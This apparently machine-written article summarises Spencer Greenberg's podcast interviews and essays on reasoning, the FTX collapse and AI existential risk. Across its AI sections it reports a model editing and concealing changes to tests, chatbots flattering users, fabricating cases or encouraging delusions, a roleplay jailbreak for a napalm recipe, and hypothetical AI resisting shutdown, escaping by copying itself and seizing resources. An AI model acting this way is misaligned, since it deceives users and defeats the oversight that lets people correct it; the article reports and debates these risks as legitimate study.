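# Spencer Greenberg's interviews and writing on AI risk

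## Who Spencer Greenberg is and how he weighs claims

Spencer Greenberg is a mathematician and entrepreneur who founded the company Spark Wave and the organisation Clearer Thinking. The organisation conducts psychology research and makes free interactive tools meant to help people think critically, decide well and reach their goals. Greenberg also hosts a podcast called Clearer Thinking, where since 2023 he has questioned people who fear that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, as well as people who doubt it or worry about something else.

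The tools are online lessons and exercises. One of them, Calibrate Your Judgement, lets people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another teaches people to form habits. Greenberg said in *What listeners think Spencer's wrong about* (2025), an episode of the podcast, that his team had tested the habit tool's techniques in a randomised trial, and that people who used the tool kept up their habits better over the following weeks than the control group did. He aims the tools at roughly the most reflective quarter of adults. He leaves children and politicians to others, because his team has no expertise in teaching children and no deep political ties.

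On the weekly podcast, a guest usually brings four ideas for a long conversation, on subjects ranging from psychology and economics to AI. The podcast had reached episode 133 by late November 2022 and episode 270 by July 2025. At first only some episodes had transcripts, but by 2024 the listings regularly linked to full ones. The transcripts help readers tell which views are Greenberg's own, because as an interviewer he often raises objections on behalf of sceptics or listeners.

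His guests often use four terms when they discuss AI. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A superintelligence would be an AI system better than any human at every cognitive task. A large language model is an AI system trained to predict text, then trained further to answer and act as its makers want. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models.

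### Stating the other side first

For the July 2025 episode, Greenberg's team collected criticisms of him in a spreadsheet, and his producer, Josh Castle, chose which to raise. Greenberg answered most of them by first giving a steelman, the strongest version of an argument one disagrees with, and then giving his own view after reflection. The criticisms touched on his tools, his call for AI companies to watermark text, and Valuism, his philosophy of finding out what one values for its own sake and acting on it.

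He sometimes accepted criticism. When readers objected to an essay in which he argued that magic exists as a psychological phenomenon that people mistake for something more, he agreed that he had used the word "magic" in an unusual sense and should have made that clearer. He conceded almost nothing to the complaint that he coins needless terms, saying that calculus would be cumbersome to discuss without a word for "derivative".

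When Castle asked whether he was against cults, Greenberg said yes, but he declined to sort groups into cults and non-cults. He uses the word for a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, each of which a group can have to a greater or lesser degree. In these groups, members credit a leader with special knowledge or abilities. The group cuts itself off from society, discourages outside information, and demands conformity and sacrifice. Much of the benefit goes to the leader, and members or leaders behave unethically. In his view, the People's Temple, the sect led by Jim Jones, meets every criterion, a multi-level marketing group might be 60% of the way to being a cult, and Apple is only a bit cult-like. He considers North Korea literally a cult. In June 2024 Greenberg had posted a study in which people answer questions about a group and receive a cult score for it.

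One listener thought that some cults do good. Greenberg steelmanned this view by saying that a cult can provide companionship and a mission, and can get people to work together on ambitious goals. He replied that any tight-knit community has these benefits. He granted that the dispute is partly about definitions, which is true, since a group can hardly be good if it scores near the top of a scale that counts exploitation and unethical conduct. The scale is still more informative than a label, because anyone using it has to say which of the properties a group has.

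He treats beliefs in the same graded way. Castle described a policymaker who is 75% sure of an economic theory and must decide whether to act on it. For decisions with modest stakes, Greenberg recommends maximising expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. Luck averages out over many small bets. He makes an exception for large stakes, where one has to consider the risk of ruin separately.

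For example, a gambler who keeps staking everything on a coin with a 51% chance of doubling the money has a favourable bet every time. After ten rounds, the expected fortune is 22% larger than the original stake, but the chance of having any money left is about one in 840. Greenberg added that many choices only look binary. A politician who is 75% sure of a policy can build in monitoring, or provisions in case it fails.

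He also bets on his claims. After Elon Musk made a hand gesture on stage at the presidential inauguration in January 2025, Greenberg wrote on Facebook that few people who saw the video without having heard about it would think it was a Nazi salute. A critic offered him ten-to-one odds, $100 against his $10, so the bet would pay on average if Greenberg had a better than one-in-eleven chance of being right. He showed the clip to 25 people who said they had heard no news about Musk for two weeks. The critic would win if at least eight of them mentioned a Nazi salute unprompted. Between four and seven did, depending on how leniently one reads their answers. Greenberg agreed afterwards that the sample was small, and that people who avoid the news might be less likely to recognise the gesture. He also said that the result was only very slight evidence about what Musk intended, and that he remained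 quite uncertain about Musk's intent.

### Research outside the journals

Clearer Thinking publishes most of its studies without peer review. Greenberg's strongest version of the objection to this is that review keeps some very poor papers out of good journals and improves mediocre ones, so an organisation that skips it may be putting out bad work. Part of his defence is that review takes an enormous amount of extra time and, in his experience as an author, has brought small improvements and never uncovered a devastating flaw. Clearer Thinking does use journals when it finds an academic collaborator who will write up and submit a study, and had recently published two peer-reviewed papers.

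He also thinks peer review works much worse than its supporters believe. Reviewers are generally unpaid and anonymous, and they seldom reanalyse the data, let alone repeat the study. He estimates that about 40% of the papers in top psychology journals 15 years ago would not replicate, meaning that repeating the experiment would not give the same result. His project Transparent Replications repeats studies from papers picked at random from the very top psychology journals, and he says it has found many serious problems that reviewers missed. The blog Astral Codex Ten announced a $40,000 grant to Greenberg as seed money for rapid replications of high-impact social science papers.

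The project also identified a problem that replication alone will not catch, which Greenberg calls importance hacking. The result would probably replicate, but the researchers mislead reviewers about what it means, so a finding of little value gets published. This differs from p-hacking, in which researchers discard inconvenient data or try many outcomes until a result reaches statistical significance, usually a p-value below 0.05.

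None of this shows that studies that never went to reviewers are sound. Clearer Thinking generally tries new tools on 40 random Americans and then on volunteer testers, and Greenberg says that public criticism has made his work much better. This kind of feedback is good for finding what confuses or annoys people, but it is less likely to expose a faulty statistical analysis. Having outsiders repeat Clearer Thinking's own studies would be closer to what Transparent Replications does.

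Much of the research relies on asking people about themselves. Greenberg said such answers can be unreliable because people lie about embarrassing things, click through surveys carelessly, forget, flatter themselves, and cannot observe their own subconscious processes. He thinks careful design addresses much of this. In one anonymous survey, more than 20% of respondents admitted cheating on a romantic partner, which he takes as a sign of candour, though the figure cannot show how many others had cheated but did not admit it. When his team asks people how rational they are, he treats the answers as a record of what people believe about themselves rather than a measure of their rationality.

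### Explaining Sam Bankman-Fried

Greenberg's most sustained attempt to weigh rival explanations concerns Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was the most famous donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and he had said he would give away nearly all his wealth. In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits but could not. A year later, as Prospect reported, a New York jury convicted him on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

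Greenberg first took up the subject in *The FTX catastrophe* (2022), a podcast episode of more than three hours with five guests. He wrote in *Sense-making around the FTX catastrophe* that he had seen less effort to understand the event than he would have liked. He barely knew Bankman-Fried. He had recorded an earlier episode with him about crypto technology and met him a couple of times, and remembered him as smart, quick and overconfident. Clearer Thinking was connected to FTX's philanthropy through a grants programme for which its team evaluated over 630 proposals. FTX collapsed and the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned in the same week that the team published its lessons from the programme, and Clearer Thinking had to work out what this meant for its grant recipients.

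Nine days after the verdict, Greenberg published an essay, *Who is Sam Bankman-Fried (SBF) really?* (2023). He drew on the public record, Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, and confidential conversations with people who had known Bankman-Fried, to whom he showed the essay before publication. He focused on whether Bankman-Fried believed in effective altruism and whether he had what Greenberg calls "deficient affective experience", or DAE. A person has DAE if they feel little or no emotional empathy at the suffering of others, little or no guilt, or both. The phrase also names one of the main traits in a standard description of psychopathy. When readers asked why he did not write "sociopath", Greenberg answered that his term is narrower and carries fewer false associations.

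Three combinations seemed plausible to him:

- Bankman-Fried was a sincere effective altruist with ordinary emotions who never meant to defraud anyone. Incompetence and bad luck caused the disaster, perhaps with help from a naive utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces the most well-being overall.
- He was sincere and also had DAE, and the two together shaped what he did.
- He had DAE and only pretended to believe, as part of a long con for wealth, status, pleasure or power.

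Greenberg set aside the theory that Sam Bankman-Fried was a pretender without DAE, because he could not explain why such a person would have lied about his beliefs so constantly, starting before FTX existed.

Greenberg thinks people refrain from doing harm because of empathy, guilt, imitation of those around them, beliefs about right and wrong, and fear of punishment. DAE matters to the explanation because someone with it lacks empathy, guilt, or both, though the other restraints may still keep them quite well behaved. Greenberg says he knows people with DAE who work to make the world better, and others who frighten him.

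Bankman-Fried's own account supports the innocent version. After the collapse, he told an interviewer that he had never tried to commit fraud and had not knowingly mixed FTX's funds with those of Alameda, his trading firm. But three senior colleagues pleaded guilty. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and advised the Future Fund, was a useful witness to Bankman-Fried's beliefs. Greenberg interviewed him in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried in 2012, before effective altruism was popular, and thought that pretending since then would make it "the most wild long con ever". However, Bankman-Fried agreed in an interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of ethics was mostly a front. That remark is hard to use as evidence because his honesty is in doubt.

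Greenberg's evidence for DAE relies heavily on Bankman-Fried's own words, among them "In a lot of ways, I don't really have a soul". FTX's chief operating officer looked into the collapse and concluded that Bankman-Fried had no empathy, and several people told Greenberg that he was manipulative. MacAskill said only "maybe". He said that depression, autism or medication can make a person seem emotionally flat, and that Bankman-Fried had shown what looked like remorse, including a very long analysis of his mistakes after an early staff revolt at Alameda. Greenberg replied that people can regret a mistake without feeling guilt, and that autistic and depressed people generally have empathy, even when others fail to see it.

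In 2024 Greenberg concluded that Bankman-Fried very likely believed in the principles of effective altruism, or at least in utilitarianism, and that it was reasonably likely he had DAE "or something like it". This is a hypothesis about a man Greenberg hardly knew, and Greenberg does not present it as a diagnosis.

A commenter on the essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, objected that much of the evidence for DAE, such as lies to customers and Congress, fits many people who do not have it. Greenberg answered with the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the new odds. If people with DAE lie more than others, the factor is above 1 and a lie counts as evidence, even though most liars do not have DAE.

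The commenter accepted this and asked how strong the evidence was. If, for illustration, one person in fifty has DAE and having it doubles the chance of telling such a lie, then one lie raises the probability of DAE from 2% to about 4%. A second lie would less than double it again, because someone who deceives customers will probably deceive legislators too. The lies are evidence against honest incompetence, but they do little to distinguish a fraudster with DAE from one without it, because nearly all deliberate fraudsters lie to customers.

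Greenberg's list of theories does not include one in which Bankman-Fried committed fraud without having DAE. A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that a sincere effective altruist with ordinary emotions could have committed fraud on purpose, for the greater good. Greenberg replied that he did not rank this among the three likeliest theories, and asked for evidence. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (Dorf on Law, 2023) takes a similar view to the reader's, arguing that Bankman-Fried was a genuine altruist who broke the law to have more to give, following a philosophy in which the ends justify the means. MacAskill doubts this because the fraud was a terrible bet by any utilitarian calculation and no cost-benefit analysis of it ever came to light. Greenberg also knew of no evidence for such a calculation, but he recalled Bankman-Fried saying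 that he would stake the whole world on a gamble with slightly favourable odds, the sort of bet that Greenberg's own exception for ruin is meant to prevent.

Greenberg had written that effective altruists condemned the crimes almost universally. One reader replied that between a third and a half of the effective altruists he knew well were privately unsure whether fraud for a good cause was wrong. Greenberg agreed that hidden support probably exceeds visible support, but said the near-total lack of public support is still evidence that support is rare. He had met barely any supporters in private either, he said. He told MacAskill that young effective altruists often strike him as all-out utilitarians, while senior figures talk about moral uncertainty and rules one should not break.

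Greenberg and MacAskill disagreed about how to prevent fraud. Greenberg thinks of wrongdoing as character multiplied by incentives, and suggested that certain traits might make a person in power five or ten times more likely to commit a major fraud. He would therefore try to spot dangerous people as well as improve oversight. MacAskill puts more weight on boards, feedback and incentives, because character is hard to measure and many notorious fraudsters had been widely admired. He cited an analysis that found fraud at 1% or 2% of the companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. This supports his view, since at that rate, even if a trait raised the risk tenfold, at least four in five people with the trait would be innocent. A LessWrong commenter thought studying motives was unnecessary, because people should stay away from any investment that promises returns impossible without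 crime, whatever the founder believes.

MacAskill draws the same lesson for AI. He thinks proper oversight of AI companies and incentives to build safe systems matter more than having "the good guys" in charge of developing AI, which is what some people who worry about its dangers want most.

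## Whether advanced AI could kill everyone

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Greenberg asked Nate Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares answered that building it any time soon, with anything like today's methods, would be "a death sentence". He thinks it would make no difference whether good people were in charge of building superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He used to do technical research on how to point AI systems at chosen goals, but stopped mainly because the rest of the field was moving much faster.

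Greenberg heard much the same argument from two other guests. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI alignment company Conjecture, made it in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (June 2023), as did Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (May 2026). They argue that AI can become far more capable than people, and that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended. A very capable AI with other goals would gather resources and resist anyone who tried to stop it. People would therefore lose control of the world, and probably die. None of the three thinks the AI would have to be conscious or hate anyone.

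### How far AI could surpass people

Leahy said humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the planet because their intelligence lets them build technology and reshape their surroundings. A human brain is limited in size and runs on about 20 watts, whereas computers can be faster and have more memory, and programs are easy to copy. Bourgon thinks a superintelligence would probably outdo all humans combined. He thinks even comparing it to an Einstein in every subject would understate its abilities, and that the gap would be more like the one between a person and a mouse.

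Greenberg told Soares that many people expect AI progress to level off. Soares hopes it will, but he pointed out that AI often advances in leaps. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, an observer could have doubted that its methods would lead much further. Large language models, which could do far more, arrived a couple of years later. So even if language models stop improving, nobody knows how long the next invention will take. Soares argues only that the timing is uncertain, and this is a good reason to think so. He can imagine superintelligence arriving in under two years or in 12. Greenberg said that even people who expect it in 100 years would find it hard to be confident that it isn't 10 or 20 years away.

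In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), Greenberg told the writer Darren McKee that when people ask him about AI, he usually starts by asking them to imagine an AI that does a job as well as 99% of the people who do it. They discuss what would follow, and only then how far away such a system is. This keeps people from mistaking a disagreement about timing for a disagreement about danger.

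In the 2026 episode, Greenberg raised a different objection, that the smartest people do not run the world and that power often goes to people who are persuasive or good at getting attention. Bourgon replied that he uses "intelligence" as shorthand for all the thinking people do, including persuasion and strategy. Charm and mathematical talent may be separate in humans, but he sees no reason they must be in a machine. He has also seen awkward people become more charismatic by working at it, which suggests that general ability helps people acquire other skills.

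Greenberg added that great marketers are often not the people with the highest IQs. But for an AI, learning to persuade may be much like learning to solve IQ problems, since both involve a general learning method and plenty of training data. This answers the objection in principle. In practice, though, a computer can check a mathematical answer at once, while a plan for gaining political power might take years to succeed or fail. An AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics well before it became good at politics.

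Greenberg said that numbers would also matter, because a billionaire can hire people but does not have a data centre full of a million geniuses who do exactly as they are told. He compared the advantage that much better technology could bring to that of guns over swords. Bourgon said that one existing model, Mythos from the AI company Anthropic, seemed to be at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

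### Whether training gives an AI the right goals

Soares says that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. They write the procedure that uses huge amounts of data to adjust a network, but not the resulting network itself. If an AI tries to escape during a test, nobody can find and switch off the line of code responsible. When ChatGPT flattered users too much, he says, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, which largely did not work.

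In 2023 Leahy said that "we have no idea how these systems work". When Greenberg called this a bit of an exaggeration, Leahy amended it to "basically no idea". He said that a network is a list of billions of numbers and that he could not tell anyone why GPT had given a particular answer. Greenberg's objection seems stronger now than it did then. In 2026 he told Bourgon about research in which scientists had found parts of a model that tracked emotions such as anger and disgust, and had changed the model's behaviour by intervening on them. But scientists can find where a model represents anger and still be far from knowing what goals it has. Bourgon still considers this lack of understanding the most convincing reason to think superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

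Greenberg listed for Soares what developers do to make a model behave after it has learned to predict text. They train it on good answers written by people, and ask people which of two answers they prefer. They can train a second model to predict those preferences and use it to train the first. They also give the model written instructions. Greenberg asked why these steps were not enough.

Soares answered with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children. A taste for sweet and fatty food helped them do so because such food was scarce, and early humans ate fairly healthily as a result. Once people could manufacture food, the same taste led them to Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people wanted and what evolution had selected for became a large one when they gained new options. Soares expects a similar difference to grow in an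 AI that seems helpful during training, once it gains new options.

The analogy shows that this can happen, but developers, unlike evolution, can notice a bad tendency and train against it. Greenberg asked why later training could not override the unwanted drives. Soares said that retraining usually produces a different set of strange drives. His example was Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk had found too "woke". After some retraining, it started calling itself "MechaHitler". This one clumsy attempt is weak evidence about what careful retraining could achieve.

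Greenberg also asked Leahy about the common objection that a really intelligent AI, if asked for coffee, would know that the person doesn't want it to kill anyone on the way to the kitchen. Leahy agreed that it might know this, but said the problem was whether it would care. ChatGPT could explain quite well what its creators intended, yet a cleverly worded request could still get it to ignore them. Soares gave a similar example. Chatbots say that someone showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep, but in actual conversations some have told such people they were the chosen one.

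Philosophers call the general point the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle go with any goal. Bourgon stressed that the thesis establishes little. It counters the assumption that a smarter system must also be kinder, but it does not show that training will produce bad goals. Showing that would require evidence of how trained systems behave.

Greenberg gave the example of a designer who tells an AI to get as many points as possible in a video game, expecting it to learn to race well. Instead, it goes round in circles and exploits a glitch that keeps adding points. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its author did not intend. Greenberg explained that a problem usually has many solutions, and the AI may not settle on the one the designer had in mind. McKee compared it to making a room look tidy for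 guests by stuffing clutter into a closet.

In the game, the AI maximises exactly what its designer asked for, but the designer asked for the wrong thing. Soares thinks a more pressing problem now is that an AI may pursue something other than its stated objective. His example is a chatbot that invents court cases in a legal brief, even when the user has told it to admit ignorance. He suspects that learning to predict text left it with a drive to produce whatever most resembles a real brief, and "I don't know" does not resemble one. Greenberg pointed out that a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions could simply be earning the approval it was trained to earn. Soares conceded that the line is blurry. If nobody in the training data became psychotic, the AI could not learn from that data whether its makers wanted it to help users or flatter them.

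Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, is a better example for Soares's argument. He said that when users asked it to write a program that would pass certain tests, it sometimes edited the tests to make them easier. If a user objected, the model apologised, then edited the tests again and hid the changes better. Training that rewarded passing the tests could explain the cheating. The concealment suggests that the model cheated despite having some representation of what the user wanted.

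### Whether better behaviour is evidence of better goals

Greenberg twice suggested to Soares that developers seem to control GPT-5 far better than they controlled GPT-3. He said there are still horrendous failures, but people might think the companies are on course to solve the problem.

Soares replied that two theories predict this improvement: either developers are getting AI systems to care about the right things, or the systems have strange drives that happen to produce the right behaviour during training. Similarly, early humans had more children as they became smarter, and would have done so whether they cared about reproduction itself or would later invent birth control. He concluded that the improvement is not evidence for one theory over the other.

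This is too strong. Greenberg used the Bayes factor to weigh the evidence about Bankman-Fried, and by that measure an observation is neutral only if it is equally likely under both theories. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations comes close to neutral, because developers train for it. But Soares counts strange failures as evidence of strange drives, so a fall in the number of failures has to count at least slightly against such drives. If, for illustration, the improvement had a 90% chance under the first theory and a 60% chance under the second, the Bayes factor would be 1.5, and someone who started out undecided would become 60% confident that developers were succeeding. That is a small change, and it would be smaller still for the situations in which the theories make different predictions, which are those unlike anything in training, such as an AI having the means to overpower the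 people supervising it.

Greenberg had asked people for questions to put to Soares, and one of them contrasted climate scientists, who analyse data and build models, with AI researchers, who offer "hand-wavy theoretical arguments". Soares admitted he had no comparable statistics. He asked Greenberg to imagine testing a future dictator by letting him run a small village for a week while people watched. Good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. This fairly explains why the evidence is poor, but poor evidence is also a reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain.

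### Resources and off switches

An AI with strange goals is dangerous only if it acts on them in ways that threaten people. The guests expect such behavior because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Greenberg gave the example of an AI told to answer a scientific question. It might work out that it needs resources to run studies and start gathering them without being asked. Soares called instrumental convergence central to his argument, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and more computers.

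The same reasoning applies to being switched off. Leahy described a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. If its owner reaches for the off button, the robot stops the owner because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off, which requires no will to live. By 2023 Leahy preferred the simpler answer that people would not press the button, because companies were building AI into everything and hobbyists were running it on their own machines. Greenberg added that even if 90% of companies installed an off switch, the other 10% could still cause a disaster.

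Soares agreed that governments could install off switches in every data centre, and thought the world would be safer if they did. But he argued that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would behave well until it had copied itself somewhere else. MIRI had also tried to design simple mathematical models of an AI that would let people correct its goals, but researchers kept finding flaws in them. These failures suggest that the problem is hard, but don't show that it is unsolvable.

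Greenberg doubted that an AI would pursue its goals without limit, because people often decide they have enough. Nobody who owns a paper clip factory, for example, would end life on earth to make more paper clips. Leahy thought most people stop trying after a while. He expected AI to be more like speedrunners, who spend years learning to finish a video game a little faster, because developers build AI to get the best possible score. Greenberg preferred the explanation that people have many competing drives. Wanting to rest, be happy and protect their children keeps most of them from doing things like murdering strangers.

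Greenberg also said that an Olympic athlete would not destroy the world to win a race. Leahy asked whether the athlete would trample an ants' nest to win, and Greenberg said of course. So having several drives does not make an AI safe unless at least one of them is a concern for people strong enough to outweigh the others. Soares doubts that a little concern would help. He said that people cared about wolves but bred them into dogs because they cared more about other things.

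Soares also answered the objection himself. He argued that people who have had enough of their career turn to something else, such as family, rather than lie in a dark room for the rest of their lives. Many people who seem unambitious would still accept a billion dollars or wish for world peace. Developers could build a lazy AI, he argued, but it would not be profitable. These replies make it likely that some AI systems will be ambitious, but they do not show that ambition has to extend to the whole planet.

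### From making money to the end of the world

Greenberg finds the instruction "Make me as much money as possible" easier to think about than the common example of an AI that turns everything into paper clips, because many companies might really give an AI that instruction. Leahy had already seen a similar instruction in AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could make plans, search the web and act on the results. When he started an early version, the suggested example goal was to make as much money as possible.

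Leahy asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with no mercy or fear, all trying to make money. They might trade shares, or turn to hacking and blackmail if those paid better. Greenberg replied that there was "still a big gap between that and the end of the world". He thought the AI would need vastly greater abilities to end the world, and that it might seek them first as a way to make more money.

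He then suggested breaking the gap into steps. In his example, a thousand such minds might make a billion dollars and use it to create 100,000 more, which might then build an army of drones. Each step seemed plausible to him. A chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of completing all five is about 33%. But this is only one of many possible routes, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route.

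Greenberg told McKee in December 2023 that any vivid story about an AI disaster is very likely to be wrong, because it picks one possibility out of a huge number, and that critics can fairly attack it for that. But without a story, he said, people have only abstractions, which they find hard to imagine. Leahy avoids the problem by comparing AI to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He cannot predict Carlsen's moves, but he knows Carlsen will win. The comparison holds only if intelligence decides the outcome as completely as it does in chess, where both players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start without factories or soldiers.

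Later in the 2023 interview, Greenberg presented the view of a sceptic who could see how AI might do great harm but not why everyone would die. Leahy told a deliberately silly story about an AI that loves building obelisks. It digs up mountains for stone, people object, and it gets rid of them because they are in the way and have nuclear weapons. Soares thinks people would die as a side effect, like ants when a skyscraper is built. Neither story requires the AI to improve itself, a familiar idea that Soares called "not central at all" to his argument.

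Greenberg also mentioned the hope that smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act. Leahy replied that people had reacted far too late to Covid despite 20 years of warnings. He said that with exponential growth, people can only react too early or too late. Soares thinks the first serious failure could be the last, because a superintelligence would not reveal a problem while people could still fix it. The hope is more reasonable if AI systems become dangerous before they become good at hiding the danger.

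### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some of these warnings come from the companies building AI, and critics call those warnings a gimmick to make the technology look powerful enough to deserve hundreds of billions of dollars. When Greenberg brought this up in 2026, Bourgon said he did not find it compelling, because a company that wanted investment could talk about power and profit without mentioning human extinction. He added that the leaders of the main companies had taken the danger seriously before they had anything to sell. Greenberg agreed that it would be a strange strategy, since telling regulators that a product might end the world is likely to attract regulation.

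Less senior staff at AI companies have since issued warnings too. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Supporting Coxon's accusation seems unlikely to help Anthropic's sales.

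Soares believes that experts tend to understate their fears. He told Greenberg that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton tells world leaders the risk is at least 10%, but that Hinton has said in an interview that his own estimate is nearer 50% and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. All this is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that it is justified, since these people rely on much the same arguments as Leahy and Soares.

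### What Greenberg himself expects

Greenberg did not give a probability of catastrophe in his interviews with Leahy, Soares or Bourgon, and his questions do not reveal what it would be. Soares expects AI to kill him, and says people often mishear this as a warning about a tiny risk. Bourgon's estimate moves between about 25% and 75% depending on the day, and he considers anything close to double digits unacceptable.

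Greenberg himself told Leahy in June 2023 that it seemed "just a matter of time" until a system like AutoGPT did something awful, for example once someone connected it to email. He also rejected the idea that human extinction might be for the best, arguing that people who say so do not actually want their friends and children to die. That December he told McKee that standard forecasting tools may not work well for AI. He said chip speeds and spending growth can be projected, but the things that matter most are harder to model.

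In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), Greenberg spoke to Gabriel Alfour, who founded Conjecture with Leahy. Alfour fears that technology will let people build weapons that can destroy civilisation before institutions can prevent their use. Greenberg said that humanity is becoming far more powerful without necessarily becoming much wiser.

In May 2026 he told Bourgon that he would still be worried if people could control superintelligent systems, because "they would give so much power to whoever had control of them". An AI successfully trained to do exactly what its owner wanted would remove the threat Soares describes, but it would give its owner more power than an AI that sometimes disobeyed.

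## Whether to slow AI development, and why informed people disagree

Most guests who told Greenberg that advanced AI could kill everyone want companies to slow down or stop. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, thinks they should speed up, partly for safety reasons.

### The case for speed

In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), Hoffman said every month of delay is a loss, because AI could soon put a medical assistant and a tutor on the phones of billions of people who lack a doctor or a decent school. He said larger models had so far been easier to align. He also thought the leading companies cared about safety, so a pause would hold them back while less careful developers carried on.

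Greenberg replied that even if alignment gets easier as models get smarter, the failures get more dangerous. Someone had tricked ChatGPT into giving a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a grandmother who used to read such recipes at bedtime. That did little harm, since the recipe was already online. But a smarter model might help a bomb-maker find ingredients and fix mistakes, and a later one might order the ingredients itself and disguise what they were for. If failures became ten times rarer but each did a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm would be ten times greater. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry about AI was that it would help bad actors.

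For that reason he opposes releasing powerful models for anyone to download and retrain. Greenberg agreed that models are safer on a company's servers, where the company can monitor their use. But he expected open models to follow about a year behind the best ones, and thought nobody could prevent this. Hoffman accepted this and hoped that the best models would defend people against the others. Having careful companies in the lead helps less if open models catch up quickly.

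Hoffman doubts that anyone can see far enough ahead to say AI will become dangerous, though he doesn't deny that it could. Current methods, he argues, might level off or produce only "savants" that are brilliant at some things and poor at others. He expects people working with AI to outperform AI alone at many tasks for a long time. Greenberg pointed out that in chess this period lasted only a few years, after which human help made the computer play worse.

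### Pausing until AI is safe

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he proposed that nobody train the largest models until developers can make them "provably safe", with a mathematical guarantee against very dangerous behaviour. People could keep using existing models. He was especially worried about AI finding software flaws that the software's developers don't know about. He put the price of one such flaw at around $100,000. If AI could find them for a few cents, attackers could exploit them during the weeks it takes to repair the software.

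Greenberg objected that an AI that can check its user's code for flaws could also check someone else's, and couldn't tell whose code it was. Provable safety would therefore seem to rule out any AI that can debug. Meindertsma conceded that he didn't know how to build a provably safe system, or even how to define one exactly. Greenberg said a flashlight isn't provably safe either, because someone could kill a person with it. He added that a company founder might complain that there was no clear test for when work could resume.

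Meindertsma would leave the test for ending a pause to mathematicians and safety experts. He argued that society can end a pause but can't undo the creation of superhuman AI. This is a good reason to prefer a pause when the danger is unclear, but a pause can also do irreversible harm. If it delays a cure, some patients will die waiting for it. This matters more the longer the pause lasts, and a pause that ends only when someone meets an undefined standard could be very long.

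Greenberg also asked why AI should be treated differently from electricity or the internet, which society managed without a pause. His own answer was that he takes the danger seriously when he imagines a company switching on a million copies of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, each working at a thousand times human speed. Some people who want faster progress hope to spread such power by giving everyone a superintelligence. Greenberg thought this would be extremely unstable unless somebody first worked out how to stop the systems from doing harm.

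### Whether rivals would stop too

Kat Woods, who runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear, answered Hoffman's worry about less careful developers in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024). When Greenberg asked whether slowing down was plausible with hundreds or thousands of companies working on AI, she said regulation slows technology all the time. As examples, she said that society decided against cloning humans and that few countries have nuclear weapons, although she thinks most want them. She expects AI to be easier to hold back than nuclear weapons because nobody has yet invented the AI she fears, while North Korea could copy a bomb that others had invented.

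Cloning is a weak precedent for slowing AI, since a cloned person offers a government little money or military power. Greenberg later suggested nuclear power to MIRI's Malo Bourgon as a better precedent, since governments had drastically slowed it. Bourgon agreed and called the slowdown a tragedy. The example shows that governments can hold back a valuable technology and can do so for poor reasons.

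Greenberg asked Woods whether developers would move to a country without a pause. She expected some to try. But she said a country that had stopped would press others to stop, as Britain campaigned against slavery abroad after abolishing it at home. She also said the heads of AI companies already claim that the only reason they can't slow down is that their rivals won't.

Greenberg doubted that all the AI companies wanted to stop, since some might just not want anyone to get ahead of them. Woods granted this and proposed holding them to what they had said. Their motives matter for any agreement because a company that mainly wants to win has a reason to cheat, whereas one that would rather see everyone stop than everyone race has a reason to keep its promise if it can check on the others.

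### Autonomy and control

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he argued that the more autonomous an AI is, the less anyone can control it, because autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input and control depends on that input. An AI working a thousand times faster than its supervisor would lose a lot of time waiting for an answer to every question, so it would make most decisions itself.

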